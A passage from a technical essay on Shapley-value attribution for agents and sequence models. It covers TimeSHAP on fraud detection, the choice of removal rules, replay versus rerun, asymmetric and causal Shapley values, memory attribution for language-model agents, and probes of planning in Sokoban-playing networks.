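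The obvious remedy is to make each piece of information one player. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) does something similar for sequences of measurements, grouping related variables over a stretch of time into one player. In the corridor, a single player called "the direction", covering both the cue and any memory of it, would get 0.25 however many frames or notes it included. But we could then no longer tell whether the agent used its note or looked back at the frame.

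### TimeSHAP and bank fraud

TimeSHAP removes an event by replacing it with an average event, in which every feature has its mean value in the training data. The network scores the altered sequence, which may be a history no real client could produce. The players can be events, features across the whole sequence, or cells (one feature of one event). Whether the players are events or features, the attributions sum to the score of the real sequence minus the score of a sequence made up entirely of average events.

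A sequence of 139 events has 2¹³⁹ coalitions, so TimeSHAP usually has to estimate the shares from a sample of 32,000. It fits a linear model to the sampled scores:

$$\text{score}\approx w_0+\sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here z_i is 1 if event i is present and 0 if not, and w_i is the estimated share of event i. The fitting procedure, taken from an earlier method called KernelSHAP, gives infinite weight to the full and empty coalitions. The model must match those two scores exactly, so the shares always sum correctly, but the individual estimates can still be very poor. When Bento and colleagues repeated the calculation ten times on full-length sequences, the standard deviation of the shares was 1.71 times their mean.

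Merging old events into one player reduces both the cost and the noise. The algorithm works backwards from the latest event. At each step it splits the sequence into an older and a recent block and computes the older block's exact share, which takes only four coalitions:

$$w_{\text{old}}=\tfrac12\bigl[f(\text{old})-f(\text{none})\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f(\text{all})-f(\text{recent})\bigr]$$

where f is the network's score with only the named events present. At the first split where this share is smaller than a chosen tolerance, the algorithm stops and treats the whole older block as one player.

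*Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) describes this procedure as assuming that only recent events are relevant, which is a little harsh because the algorithm tests the assumption on each sequence. In the corridor, the cue's share of 0.25 would stop the algorithm from merging anything. But it can only merge events from the beginning of the sequence, so a thousand blank frames between the cue and the junction would all remain separate players. It also checks only the block's total share, so two old events with shares of 0.3 and −0.3 could both be merged into the block because their shares cancel out.

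Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to a network that detects takeovers of bank accounts, using about 20 million logins, transactions and changes to account settings. They explained only sequences that the network had flagged as fraud. On 1,000 of these, with a tolerance of 0.025, merging cut the median length from 138.5 events to 14. The mean fell proportionally less, from 182.1 to 32.9, and one sequence still had 1,130 events. The percentage of sequences short enough for exact calculation rose from 10% to 58.3%. Averaged over all the sequences, the standard deviation of the shares was still 0.98 times their mean.

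TimeSHAP attributed 41% of the score to the latest event on average and 59% to earlier events. Bento and colleagues present this split as a sign that TimeSHAP accounts for sequences, because other methods would give the latest event 100%. But a method that freezes the memory has the latest event as its only player, so it gives that event 100% whatever the network does. It also divides a different total, the change in score from replacing the latest event alone.

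One flagged account had a score of 0.84, but its latest transaction had a share of only 0.001. A change to the account's settings four events earlier got 0.48. A login and two transactions followed, and the second of these transactions got 0.24. Fraud analysts recognise this pattern from many stolen accounts, and the earlier events were evidently enough for the network to flag this one. With the memory frozen, there would probably have been almost nothing to divide, and the explanation would have missed every event that led to the flag.

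The client's age had one of the largest average feature shares, 0.09, which led to the discovery, in a later audit, that the network wrongly flagged older clients more often. The audit was necessary because a network can use age and still make mistakes equally often in every age group. *TempShap* (2026), a later method for forecasting models, addresses such questions more directly by dividing the model's error instead of its output.

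Two other features had a share of zero in every sequence because each had a constant value throughout the data. Replacing a constant with its average changes nothing, so these features would have been null players however the network used them.

### Measuring how far back an agent looks

Some researchers measure an agent's use of memory without dividing a payoff. In an early test, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the numbers in an Atari agent's memory state by 1% at each step and recorded how much its action scores changed. In Pong and Breakout, the scores changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They called the result preliminary because an agent at such a moment may be sensitive to any disturbance. Making an equally small change to the visual input at the same steps would have helped to show whether the agent was responding to the change in memory specifically.

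Many Atari agents of that period received their last four frames stacked as one input. A corridor agent built this way would still have the cue in its current observation at the junction. With any memory state frozen, the cue would get 0.25 for this agent and 0 for an agent that relied on recurrent memory, even if the two behaved identically. One more blank frame in the corridor would push the cue out of the stack, and the first agent would have to guess.

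Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two designs. A recurrent agent that received one frame at a time performed badly, while a network without recurrence did well with stacked frames. An agent with a memory state therefore doesn't necessarily store anything useful in it. They also found that masking any one of the three older stacked frames made little difference, but masking the latest three together brought the agent's performance close to collapse. The frames could partly replace one another, so removing them one at a time understated their importance. The networks were small, and the comparison provides little evidence about current agents.

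Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, propose a single number for how many steps an agent looks back. For a window of T steps, let x_t be the observation at step t and y_s the agent's action scores at step s. Each observation gets a weight w_t, the average strength with which small changes to it affect later action scores. Temporal Range is the average distance of the observations from the end of the window, using these weights:

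$$w_t=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{s=t+1}^{T}\left\lVert\frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x_t}\right\rVert,\qquad \hat\rho_T=\frac{\sum_{t<T} w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_{t<T} w_t}$$

If the turn at step 4 is the only action in the corridor that depends on an earlier frame, and that frame is the cue at step 1, the range is 3. It is still 3 if the cue changes the probability of turning right by only 0.001.

The measure has its own axioms, which apply to linear policies, where each action's score is a weighted sum of past observations. Three axioms together allow only one formula for the total before averaging. First, a policy that uses only the observation from k steps ago has a total of k times the size of its weights. Second, the contributions of separate time steps add up. Third, multiplying a policy's output by a constant multiplies its total by the constant's absolute value.

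For the average, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues replace addition with a weighted averaging rule. The rule as printed is inconsistent, because rescaling one part of a policy and adjusting its coefficient to compensate changes the answer but not the policy. Requiring the parts to have equal size before applying the rule fixes this. For real networks, they apply the formula to the derivatives at the observed inputs.

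These axioms don't include a sum rule, so the weights do not add up to an action's probability or to a change in it. They also don't show whether an observation made the action more or less likely. The advantage is that nobody has to choose a replacement for a missing observation. However, derivatives can miss an observation that matters. If a network already responds at full strength when the cue is a tenth visible, its derivative is zero once the cue is fully visible, and the cue gets no weight even though it decides the turn.

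Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained four types of network on tasks with known memory demands. In Copy-k, the agent must output what it observed k steps ago. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and needs only the current observation.

| Task | Steps the agent needs to look back | Temporal Range across the four networks |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0 | 1.9 to 12.4 |
| Copy-1 | 1 | 8.4 to 12.3 |
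| Copy-3 | 3 | 7.9 to 17.3 |
| Copy-5 | 5 | 10.5 to 17.3 |
| Copy-10 | 10 | 12.2 to 16.7 |

The range tends to rise with k, but it is a poor estimate of k. It probably exceeds k partly because it measures distance from the end of the window rather than from the action that used the observation. For an agent that perfectly copies the previous observation at every step, and so looks back only one step each time, the formula gives a range of (T − 1)/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T − 1)). This is about 7.7 for a 32-step window and grows with the window. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues derive a range of exactly k for Copy-k, but they assume the agent copies only at the final step.

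A range of about 10 in CartPole, which three of the four networks showed, is weak evidence that they rely on observations from ten steps ago. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues interpret the range that way, but their own behavioural test suggests otherwise. They rebuilt each agent's memory at every step from only its last m observations and measured the return. One of the three networks, with a range of 9.6, did best in CartPole when m was 1.

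That test is easier to interpret than the range. On Copy-10, a larger network scored 0.56 out of 1 with its full memory, 0.98 with the last 18 observations and 0.05 with the last nine. Nine observations were too few because the answer is in the eleventh most recent one. The improvement from discarding older history is more surprising. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) also found that irrelevant past observations can corrupt a recurrent agent's decisions, so memory can strongly influence an agent and make it perform worse.

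### Notes that an agent retrieves

Agents built on language models often store their memories as text and retrieve a few relevant ones for each task. These memories are natural players because a developer can include or leave out each one. *MemLens* (2026) defines a "Memory Shapley value" whose payoff is another language model's rating of how useful a set of memories is. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) runs the agent with different subsets of its stored rules, records whether it succeeds, and later retrieves the rules with higher shares more readily.

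Both methods choose which coalitions to test, but an agent in everyday use leaves only a log of which notes it retrieved and whether it succeeded. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that if the agent retrieves the same number of notes every time, even an unlimited log doesn't determine the Shapley value of any note.

The reason is visible with four notes. Suppose the agent has retrieved every possible pair, often enough for us to know each pair's success rate exactly, and that the notes' effects simply add up. Notes 1 and 2 together give a success rate of 0.4, notes 3 and 4 give 0.6, and every other pair gives 0.5. All three rows below fit these rates perfectly:

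| Success rate with no notes | Note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 | Note 4 | Sum of the four values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Because every episode contains exactly two notes, raising every note's value by 0.1 and lowering the starting rate by 0.2 changes nothing the log could record. The log shows that note 3 is worth 0.1 more than note 1, but not whether note 1 is a null player. Each row satisfies efficiency with a different total, since the log contains neither v(all players) nor v(no players). The same holds for any fixed number k of notes per episode, with the starting rate falling by k times as much as each value rises. Allowing notes to interact only adds more unknowns.

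The theorem concerns only logged data. A developer who can run this agent without any notes will learn the starting rate, which settles the example. Varying the number of notes can also help, but Behnam shows that it is often not enough. If the agent always takes the top notes from one ranking, its top three are also in its top five, and the log may still not determine their values. If each question has its own notes and comes up only once, the log determines at most one value per question. If the agent always retrieves two notes together, the log can determine at most their combined value. This case resembles the cue and its copy, except that here the data cannot determine how to divide the credit, so any split comes from the estimation method.

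Behnam checked 14 standard memory benchmarks in 55 configurations and found that none determined the value of any note, though standard estimation software would still return a number for each note. Behnam's alternative, LEDGER, first checks which values the log determines and reports the others as undetermined. It also changes what the agent retrieves by varying the number of notes and including some relevant ones that the agent has rarely used. In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, this raised the fraction of notes with a determined value from 0.001 to 0.797. It lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on HotpotQA and raised it by 2.7 points on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations.

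The figure of 0.797 assumes that the notes' effects add up without interacting, so each note adds the same amount to every coalition and Shapley's averaging over orders makes no difference. Allowing just pairs of notes to interact would create about 4.4 million unknowns in the HotpotQA test, which had 7,200 episodes. Even a value that the data determine can mislead, because the agent chooses notes to suit the question. A note it retrieves mainly for easy questions will look valuable even if the agent never needed it.

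## Removing a past observation and respecting the order of events

To compute v(S), we need a replacement for each absent player. So far this has been a blank corridor frame, an average transaction, or an average over the states an agent visits. The choice of replacement can affect the shares as much as any fact about the agent. The choice is hardest for an early event, because early events help cause later ones.

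### Three removal rules

Researchers mostly choose between three rules:

- A fixed baseline replaces each missing input with one chosen value, such as a blank frame.
- Marginal averaging fills in the missing inputs from randomly drawn data points, whatever the known inputs are, and averages the outputs.
- Conditional averaging draws only data points that match the known inputs. SVERL applies this rule to the states an agent visits.

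Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare the two kinds of averaging on f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, a function that ignores its second input. In their data the two inputs always agree, and both are 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. For the input (1, 1), the rules give:

| | Fixed baseline (0, 0) | Marginal averaging | Conditional averaging |
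|---|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(x₁) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v(x₂) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| v(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of x₁** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Share of x₂** | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

As with the y² model earlier, conditional averaging gives half of the credit to an input that the function never uses.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal averaging is correct. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers someone feeds into an algorithm. Even if x₁ and x₂ always agree in the world, someone can still enter 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. To find out what an input does to the output, we should set it by hand and let the others vary as they usually do, and marginal averaging does this. If they are right, the SHAP software uses the correct average, even though its designers defined v with conditional averages and used marginal ones only as an approximation.

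Sundararajan and Najmi have a further objection to conditional averaging. If every feature value in the data is unique, any single feature is enough to identify the data point, so all features get equal shares whatever the function does. Camera images are like this. If slight noise makes every frame in the corridor agent's recordings unique, then any frame, even one showing an empty stretch of corridor, identifies the episode. The agent's probability of turning right is 0.5 above its average, so each of the four frames gets 0.125. Treating similar frames as identical helps, but the shares then depend on how similar the frames have to be. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline.

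A fixed baseline also affects the corridor shares. With blank frames, the cue got 0.25 and the junction frame 0.75. If we instead average over noise-free recordings, with left and right cues equally common, the cue gets 0.5 and the junction frame gets 0. Every recording has the same junction frame at step 4, so restoring it adds no information. Both kinds of averaging therefore leave the junction frame in place, while a blank frame removes it.

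Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional averaging in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They point out that the other rules splice data points together, which can produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data. In one experiment, they trained a detector to find outliers among data points with 20 readings each. Normally all 20 readings agree, but in an outlier the first five disagree with the rest, so those five should get the largest shares. Marginal averaging failed to do this for about a quarter of outliers when the readings had very little noise, and for two-thirds when they had the most. Conditional averaging failed far less often. The detector made no mistakes, but marginal averaging failed because splicing readings from different data points creates new outliers, which the detector flagged.

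In another experiment, they retrained an income-predicting network to stop responding directly to a person's sex. It still made the same prediction as the original network for 98.5% of people, presumably because other features carried much of the same information. The share of the attribution assigned to sex fell to zero under marginal averaging but stayed about the same under conditional averaging.

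The two camps largely answer different questions. Marginal averaging better shows which inputs a program reads, while conditional averaging better shows what information its outputs reflect. An engineer who wants to know whether the income network reads the "sex" field should accept the zero attribution, but a regulator worried about discrimination should not. Neither rule is safe for every purpose, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against such explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

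Another option is to choose a path that stays closer to the data. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) shows that marginal Shapley values average over n! paths from a reference point to the input, each changing one feature at a time. Many of these paths stray far from the data. The paper recommends a straight line, as in integrated gradients, because it usually stays closer. For camera frames, though, a straight line brings back the problem of half-faded images.

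### Replay and rerun

An agent that misses an early observation may act differently and then see different frames. None of the three rules accounts for this when we apply them to a recorded sequence.

Suppose we change the corridor task so that the cue lights up only at step 1, at the entrance, and the agent walks in only if it has seen a cue. Otherwise it stays at the entrance and never reaches the junction. To test what happens without the cue, we can blank it out and then either feed the agent the rest of the recorded frames (a replay) or let the agent and its environment continue from there (a rerun).

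In the replay, the agent decides to stay at the entrance, but the next frame shows the corridor as if the agent had walked in. Two steps later it sees the junction. This sequence could never occur, and the agent might respond to it in any way. If it guesses, the values are the same as in the original task. In the rerun, the agent stays at the entrance, so its probability of turning right at step 4 is zero.

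| Frames present | Replay | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Cue only | 0 | 0 |
| Junction frame only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of cue** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Share of junction frame** | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Both pairs of shares sum to 1, so we can't use efficiency to choose between the tests. A replay works for studying the network itself, such as whether it still uses an old frame. We need a rerun to measure the cue's effect on the episode.

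A rerun also changes what the players are. In the replay, the junction player is one particular recorded image. In the rerun without the cue, the agent never reaches the junction, so there is no such image to show or withhold. The player is now "whatever the agent sees at step 4", which without the cue is the entrance. If the environment is random, even a rerun with every observation present may not reproduce the recorded episode. The shares then sum to a difference between expected payoffs, and the recorded payoff may differ from the expected one.

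Conditional averaging avoids impossible sequences, but it uses later observations to infer earlier ones. Suppose half of the recorded episodes have no cue, and left and right cues are equally common in the rest. The average probability of turning right is then 0.25. Seeing the junction implies that there was a cue, which raises the estimate to 0.5, and seeing the cue "right" raises it to 1. The cue gets a Shapley value of 0.625, and the junction frame gets 0.125 because it is evidence of an earlier cue.

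Reruns require a simulator or an environment that we can reset. Researchers also use reruns to assign credit to actions, which is a separate problem.

### The same choice for training data

The difference between replay and rerun also matters when the players are training examples and the learner collects its own data. Rege (2026) points out in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that an early example changes how the learner acts and therefore which examples it collects later. Attribution methods designed for fixed datasets ignore this effect on later data.

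Rege's learning rule can make the two tests disagree sharply. Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Machine A always pays out and machine B hardly ever does, but the learner starts with a 0.5 probability of playing each. After a payout, it raises the log-odds of playing that machine again by 0.5 divided by the probability it had of choosing it, so a win on an unlikely choice raises them more. In round 1 it plays B and wins, which lowers its probability of playing A to 0.27. In round 2 it plays A and wins, which raises that probability to 0.70.

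If the lucky payout had counted double, the probability of playing A after round 1 would have been only 0.12. In a replay, the learner still plays A in round 2. Because A was less likely, the win counts for more and raises the probability to 0.90, so the misleading payout seems to have helped. In a rerun from round 2, the learner will probably play B again and learn nothing. Its expected final probability of playing A is 0.21, compared with 0.39 if the payout counts once.

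Rege proves that the two effects can have opposite signs even after averaging replays over everything that might have followed. The paper informally attributes this to a zero reward pushing the learner towards the better machine, but under the paper's learning rule a zero reward changes nothing. The example above shows another way for the signs to differ.

More replays cannot solve the problem in general. Rege proves that the result of a rerun can remain unknown even if we know how likely every continuation was and what replaying each one would do, because we still don't know how the environment would respond to a changed learner. We can get this information from logs if the environment responds only to the learner's actions and the original learner had some chance of taking every action the changed learner might take. We can then give more weight to continuations that the changed learner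 would have made more likely.

This can fail for the corridor agent that waits for a cue. If every logged episode has a cue, the agent always walks in, so reweighting the logs cannot show what happens when it stays. Rege also shows that the gap between the two tests becomes very small when the learner changes only slightly with each example and keeps trying both options. But hiding a cue can completely change an agent's next action, so the gap may not be small when an observation is removed.

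### Fixing the order

Even with a removal rule in place, an ordinary Shapley value gives equal weight to orders in which an effect joins before its cause. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the user choose the weights. If P is the set of players who come before player i in order π, then

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P\cup\{i\})-v(P)\bigr]$$

where the weights w(π) are zero or positive and sum to 1.

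This keeps efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom, but it drops symmetry unless the weights treat the players alike. The three remaining axioms also allow negative weights, so Frye and colleagues are not quite right that these axioms single out this family of methods. In the original corridor task, counting the cue-first order twice and subtracting the other order once would give the cue −0.5 and the junction frame 1.5, although the cue never lowers any coalition's payoff. Excluding such methods requires a further axiom, that a player who never lowers any payoff cannot get a negative share.

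In the original task, when removed frames are replaced with blank ones, strict time order gives the cue 0 and the junction frame 1, while the reverse order gives them 0.5 each. Both satisfy efficiency. Time order also requires much less computation, with only 140 evaluations for a sequence of 139 events. The attribution then becomes a list of step-by-step gains, as in some methods for language-model agents.

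Frye and colleagues recommend putting causes first to credit root causes, yet here the root cause gets no credit because of the removal rule. Their method uses conditional averaging, which fills in the likely effects of a known cause. A blank frame leaves those effects out, so an agent that has read the cue sees only more corridor and never turns.

The test on ordered data used one-second brain recordings, each with 178 time steps, and a recurrent network trained to detect seizures. Under time order, the shares fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while the ordinary Shapley values varied less than tenfold over the whole second. The running total of the time-ordered shares closely matched the accuracy of separate networks trained on only the first part of the recordings, which supports reading each share as the extra accuracy from one more time step. The large early shares do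 not show that the early steps are special, because the recordings start at arbitrary moments and a seizure lasts for the whole second. The reverse order would presumably concentrate the credit at the end.

Putting effects before their causes can also be useful. In simulated college admissions, Frye and colleagues placed each applicant's department before gender, so that gender got credit only for what it added once the department was known. Gender's share was about zero when men and women differed only in the departments they applied to, and positive when unrecorded referrals favoured men. For an agent, putting the memory state before the cue would test whether looking at the cue again adds anything to what the agent remembers.

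### Setting an event instead of observing it

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all four axioms and change the removal rule. They define

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

The "do" means setting the inputs in S to their actual values. This affects whatever those inputs cause, but leaves their own causes unchanged. Conditional averaging instead uses the values of the inputs in S to update what we infer about both their causes and their effects.

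The backward flow can produce odd results. In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) trained a model to predict survival from health data. For one person, conditional averaging gave age a share of −0.26, as if being older were protective, although mortality in the data rose with age. This person's magnesium level was typical of someone even older, so learning their true age lowered the predicted risk. Marginal averaging gave age a share of 0.1.

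Two corridor agents show how the methods differ. Suppose the corridor wall has a strip of lights that the cue switches on, and the strip points the same way as the cue. Left and right cues are equally common. One agent reads only the strip and the other only the cue, and both always turn correctly. The junction stays in place, and the payoff is again the probability of turning right, which is 0.5 above its average.

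| Method | Strip reader: cue | Strip reader: strip | Cue reader: cue | Cue reader: strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal averaging | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional averaging | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional averaging, cue first | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the strip reader, setting the cue changes the strip and therefore the turn, so the causal method gives the cue some credit. Heskes and colleagues call this an indirect effect. Marginal averaging includes only direct effects, so it misses this one. For the cue reader, rewiring the strip would change nothing, and the causal method correctly gives the strip zero credit. Putting the cue first under conditional averaging makes the two agents look identical, even though an engineer about to remove the strip would need to know which one was using the corridor.

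The causal method needs more information than the others. The software package *shapr* (2025) requires the user to supply at least a partial causal order for both asymmetric and causal Shapley values. For causal values, the user must also say whether inputs that vary together do so because of a hidden common cause. An agent's designer knows how its observations feed into its memory and actions, but may know much less about how the environment responds.

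### When a cause and its effect should share credit

The symmetry axiom seems fair when neither of two events caused the other. Suppose an agent sees two lamps, one after the other, and turns right only if their colours differ. Each lamp is independently red or green with equal probability. Knowing one lamp's colour leaves the chance of a right turn at 0.5, and knowing both raises it to 1 when the colours differ. Under symmetry, each lamp gets a credit of 0.25. Assigning credit in time order gives the first lamp nothing and the second 0.5, although the agent needs both equally.

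Heskes and colleagues use the same calculation to criticise asymmetric Shapley values. Adding an arrow between two variables in a causal diagram can move all of the credit to one of them, even if the arrow represents an influence of zero strength. This matters for agents because we always know the order of their observations and may mistake it for a causal order. The first lamp, for example, comes before the second but does not affect it.

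Equal shares are harder to defend when one event does cause another. For the strip reader, the cue and the strip add the same amount to every coalition, so symmetry requires equal shares. But the strip only passes on the cue's direction. Someone who asks where the agent's information came from should give the cue all the credit, while someone who asks what the agent reads should give it to the strip. Heskes and colleagues cite evidence that people mostly credit the root cause in a chain of events. They suggest asymmetric causal values may be preferable when causes clearly come before their effects. Symmetric values, however, are less sensitive to mistakes in the causal diagram.

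### Giving credit to links

Shapley Flow, a method by Wang and colleagues, divides credit among the links of a causal graph. The same credit can pass through several events in turn, so there is no need to choose between crediting the cause and crediting the effect.

In the corridor task where the agent waits for a cue, the cue affects the turn by two routes. It gives the agent a direction to remember, and it makes the agent walk to the junction. Start with no cue and switch on one route at a time:

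| Order | Memory route adds | Junction route adds |
|---|---|---|
| Memory route first | 0 | 1 |
| Junction route first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With only the memory route, the agent knows the direction but is still at the entrance. With only the junction route, it arrives without a direction and guesses. The numbers match the replay shares, but here both are credited to the cue, for a total of 1. We can also create the state in which the agent is at the junction without a direction, by erasing its memory after it has entered the corridor.

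Efficiency now applies to every cut through the graph that separates the original causes from the output. Here the links leaving the cue get credits of 0.25 and 0.75, and so do the links arriving at the turn. Linearity still holds, and a link that never changes the output gets zero credit. Wang and colleagues add an axiom called boundary consistency, which requires a link to get the same credit in every cut that includes it. They don't list symmetry as a separate axiom because they build equal treatment into the way they average over orders.

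Shapley Flow also solves the earlier problem of a cue losing credit once the memory of it becomes a player, because the memory passes on all of the cue's credit. Wang and colleagues criticise causal Shapley values for the same problem, since an event can lose credit merely because its effects are also players.

This approach requires a complete causal graph. Wang and colleagues describe the graph they drew for their health data as an oversimplification. For an agent in a simulator, we can find the missing links by experiment, but in the real world we may have to guess them.

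### When the division changes partway through

A division that seems fair at the start of a project may no longer seem fair halfway through. Game theorists call a division time-consistent if recalculating it along the way leaves everyone's total unchanged. In *Cooperation in Dynamic Network Games*, Gao and Pankratova trace the problem to a 1977 paper by Leon Petrosyan. They also report a later proof that the Shapley value is not time-consistent in games where players first form partnerships and then earn payoffs.

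For example, suppose Ana and Ben can earn 12 together, and Ana and Carl can earn 6. Ben and Carl earn nothing together, nobody earns anything alone, and each person can have only one partner. The best plan is for Ana to work with Ben. Before anyone commits, Carl has a positive Shapley value because Ana could work with him instead. Once Ana and Ben have committed, she no longer has that option.

| | Ana | Ben | Carl |
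|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value before they commit | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Shapley value after they commit | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Payment when they commit | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Payment when the work is done | 6 | 6 | 0 |

After committing, Ben would gain 2 by insisting on a new calculation. In 1979, Petrosyan and Danilov proposed removing this incentive by scheduling the payments. When the partnership forms, each player receives their original share minus their share of what remains. Ben therefore pays 2 in advance, and Ana and Carl receive 1 each. The final payments then match the new Shapley values, and each player's total is what they first agreed. *Sustainable cooperation on the hybrid pollution-control game with heterogeneous players* (Wu, Tur and Ye, 2025) designs a seasonal schedule of this kind for neighbouring polluters.

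The schedule can stabilise an unfair division just as well, because the first payment makes up the difference. Other rules need no schedule, such as one that gives each player what they could earn alone and splits the rest equally. Under this rule, everyone here gets 4 both before and after the commitment, but Carl, who does nothing, gets as much as Ana.

In *Shapley Value For Differential Network Games*, Petrosyan and Yeung obtain a time-consistent division by changing the characteristic function to measure each coalition's worth along the path that all the players follow together. A replay similarly evaluates every coalition on a course of events that the full group produced.

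Attributions to observations can also change partway through an episode. In the original corridor task with blank frames, the cue's share is 0.25 and the junction frame's is 0.75. If we recalculate after step 1 with the cue fixed in place, the junction frame is the only remaining player and gets 1. We could schedule the credit as Petrosyan and Danilov do, with 0.25 for the cue and −0.25 for the junction frame at step 1, and then 1 for the junction frame at step 4. But their schedule is meant to keep players from leaving an agreement, which doesn't apply to observations, so here it would only make the credits add up to the original shares. Strict time order needs no such correction, because it gives the junction frame 1 both before and after the agent sees the cue.

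## Actions that follow a plan made earlier

In the corridor, the agent's memory held a fact that one of its frames had shown. Memory can also hold something the agent computed that no frame showed, such as a route through a maze. Once an agent has chosen a route, the frame it sees when it acts may only trigger the next move.

Suppose an agent sees a puzzle with two exits, and only the left one leads out. The puzzle stays on the screen for steps 1 and 2, then a green light replaces it at step 3 and the agent goes left. Without the light, the agent would stay where it is. If the agent's memory is frozen, the light therefore gets the whole payoff for going left, as the junction frame did in the corridor, even though the light looks the same whichever exit is correct.

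### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The best evidence that trained agents follow plans made earlier comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network called DRC to play it with ordinary reinforcement learning and no model of the game or search procedure. The best version runs its three layers three times on each frame and carries the result forward to the next step. It solved 99% of the standard test levels.

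Every Sokoban frame shows the whole board, so the agent doesn't need its memory to store facts, and anything the memory contributes is computation. That contribution may be very small on easy levels. Guez and colleagues also trained a smaller network whose memory they erased at every step, and it still solved about 95% of the easy levels. They built their "medium" set from levels that this network failed to solve in ten attempts.

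In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a DRC agent's memory using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal numbers. They decided against saliency maps, citing the Atari study by Atrey and colleagues, because these can depend on subjective interpretation. One of their probes takes the 32 numbers that a layer stores for a single square and predicts which way the agent will next push a box off that square, if it ever does. Another predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes that used the board directly, which suggests the network had already computed the moves.

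In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent and tested similar probes on harder levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

A probe can find information the network never uses, so both groups also edited the memory. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction to the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random patterns of similar size.

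| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and some random patterns did much better than others. Perhaps many strong disturbances on the short route are enough to make the agent avoid it. The box edits in layer 3 are harder to explain this way, because random patterns almost never worked there.

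Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tried to change the direction of individual moves at 24,000 points in difficult standard levels. Edits to the box plan changed the push as intended 49.3% of the time. Many failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the three other directions worked. Edits to the agent's own planned path succeeded only 7.1% of the time, even though the probe predicted that path fairly well. A later paper suggests this is because the planned path affects the next move only when the agent is not pushing a box.

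*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found the plan without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, which the paper calls path channels, high values mark the squares along a future path. Many of these channels represent a single direction, so a high value on a square means a box there will be pushed that way. If two boxes are going to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second move until the first box has passed, and the move then passes to a short-term channel. The network has therefore chosen the direction of the second push well before the frame in which it happens.

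To test whether the agent relies on these path channels, the researchers erased the information the channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from a single observation. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

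These are removal effects, and they need not sum to the effect of erasing both groups of channels. Computing Shapley values for the two groups would take one more experiment that erases both together. If that lowered the solve rate by D, the path channels would get (D + 47.1)/2 and the others (D − 47.1)/2. The difference is 47.1 whatever D is, so the experiment isn't needed to tell which group matters more.

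### Thinking steps and the null player

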